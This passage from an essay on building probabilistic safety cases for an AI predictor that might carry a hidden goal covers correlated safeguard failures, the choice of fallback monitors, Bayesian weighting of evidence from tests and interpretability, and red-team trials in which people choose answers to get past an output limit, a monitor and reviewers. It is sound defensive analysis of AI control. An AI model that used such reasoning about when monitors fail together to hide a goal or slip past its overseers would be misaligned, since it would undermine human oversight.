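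Credit is easiest to defend for a leg whose argument never mentions goals. Suppose the scaffold can release only answers from a short list that people have checked in advance, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. The leg can then fail only if the list or the code has a flaw. Say the chance of a flaw is 0.01, and assume that a predictor with a hidden goal would always find and exploit it. The hidden-goal branch then contributes at most

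0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

which is 24 times less than before.

The developer can multiply here as long as a flaw in the list or the code is no more likely when training has produced a hidden goal. The product bound that Littlewood and Rushby proved for two-channel systems depends on a similar condition. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the bound applies only in special cases. An assessor could still suspect that a team that got the training wrong also made mistakes in the list. If that suspicion raised the 0.01 to 0.03, the contribution would be 0.003, still much lower than 0.024.

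The developer's proposed service has no such list, so she can't claim the lower figure of 0.001 for it. She could offer a restricted service first and claim that figure for the restricted service.

### When another leg helps

Adding a fallback leg multiplies the 0.24 by the chance that the new leg fails when there is a hidden goal and all the others have failed. That chance may be very different from the leg's average failure rate. Suppose the developer considers a second monitor that fails only 5% of the time on average but 95% of the time in this situation, because it resembles the existing one. Adding it would reduce the 0.24 to 0.228. A crude rule that fails 40% of the time regardless of what happens to the other safeguards would reduce it to 0.096, making it a much better addition even though it fails eight times as often on average.

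*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* likewise concludes that research funding should often favor techniques that don't share failure modes with the others, even over techniques that are less likely to fail.

To check whether a new leg adds protection, the developer can try to describe a situation in which every existing leg has failed and the new one still holds. This is easy for a spending cap. The predictor has misled the users, the monitor and the reviewer, but the software still blocks any transfer above the permitted amount. She will struggle to describe such a situation if the new leg is a second report by the same reviewers on the same test results. That report makes the safety case longer and perhaps more persuasive, but it doesn't make joint failure less likely.

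Two legs may also fail to back each other up because their evidence covers different uses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) advises against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes and "mismatched validity boundaries". If the developer has tested her monitor only on chemistry questions and her reviewers only on financial forecasts, she has evidence for only one safeguard on each subject.

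Evidence for the goal-free claim needs a different check, since it supports a leg that already exists. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence E₂ adds to a first piece E₁ in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The ratio is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. Suppose the predictor has passed a set of behavioural tests, and the developer is now 90% confident that it has no goal. She could run more tests of the same type, which 99% of goal-free predictors and 97% of those with a hidden goal would pass. A pass would raise her confidence only to 90.2%, because she expected it either way.

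Suppose researchers can examine the network's internal workings, and that 90% of goal-free predictors would pass this examination but only 30% of those with a hidden goal. A pass would raise her confidence that the predictor has no goals to 96.4%. If the safeguards still failed together 24% of the time given a hidden goal, the hidden-goal branch would fall from 0.024 to about 0.0086. That figure would be too low if predictors that can hide a goal from the examiners are also better at getting past safeguards.

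The examination helps more than the extra tests, even though an honest predictor is more likely to fail it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well evidence separates a claim from its negation. They measure this with the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), which Good and Turing developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. The ratio is 3 for the examination and only about 1.02 for the extra tests. But the 30% also needs evidence, and researchers can't get it without examples of predictors that they know have hidden goals.

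### Evidence for a lower conditional failure probability

The developer can lower the 0.24 only with evidence about what would happen if the predictor had a hidden goal. Testing each safeguard separately is a poor way to get that evidence, because the chain rule requires each safeguard's failure rate in cases where the earlier ones have already failed. She should therefore test the safeguards in sequence. A red team that knows everything the predictor could plausibly know about the safeguards chooses answers to serve an assigned goal, and reviewers see only the answers that get past both the output limit and the monitor.

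Suppose 200 answers get that far and the reviewers wrongly approve 120 of them. This suggests 0.6 for the last factor in the chain instead of the 0.8 she assumed. The chance that all three safeguards fail becomes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18,

and the hidden-goal branch contributes 0.018. She still has to argue that the predictor wouldn't choose more convincing answers than the red team did. But this experiment addresses the right conditional probability, and reviewers who see a thousand ordinary answers would give her no comparable evidence.

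The developer can also ask for estimates from assessors who start from different premises. Britain's safety principles for nuclear facilities, which Bishop and colleagues quote, require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, and an independent assessment of the test programme. She could go further and tell one group to assume the predictor has a hidden goal, without showing them the case for the goal-free claim. Nobody would have persuaded that group that the predictor was honest, so they would not have that reason to dismiss an alarm.

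Assessors will disagree, and the way she combines their answers can bring the independence assumption back in. Suppose an optimist gives each of the three safeguards a 0.1 chance of failing, given a hidden goal and the failure of the earlier ones, while a pessimist gives each a 0.7 chance. If the developer averages the figures for each safeguard first, she gets 0.4 three times and a joint failure probability of 0.4³ = 0.064. But if the pessimist is right about one safeguard, he is probably right about the others. She should multiply within each assessor's view and then average the results, which gives

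(0.1³ + 0.7³) / 2 = 0.172.

This is more than two and a half times as high, even though it uses the same six estimates. The calculation also assumes that she trusts the assessors equally and that one of them is right throughout.

For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which quantities affect which others, with a probability table for each quantity. In their example, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for judging the results is unreliable. The rate falls to 13% if, before testing starts, the assessors require a specification that is easy to test against. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented the probabilities, and they value such models mainly for exploring how a conclusion depends on its inputs.

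The developer's red-team results likewise depend on the people who judge whether an answer was dangerous. If those people often miss harm, a thousand more trials will mostly repeat their mistakes, and she would do better to spend the money checking their judgement.
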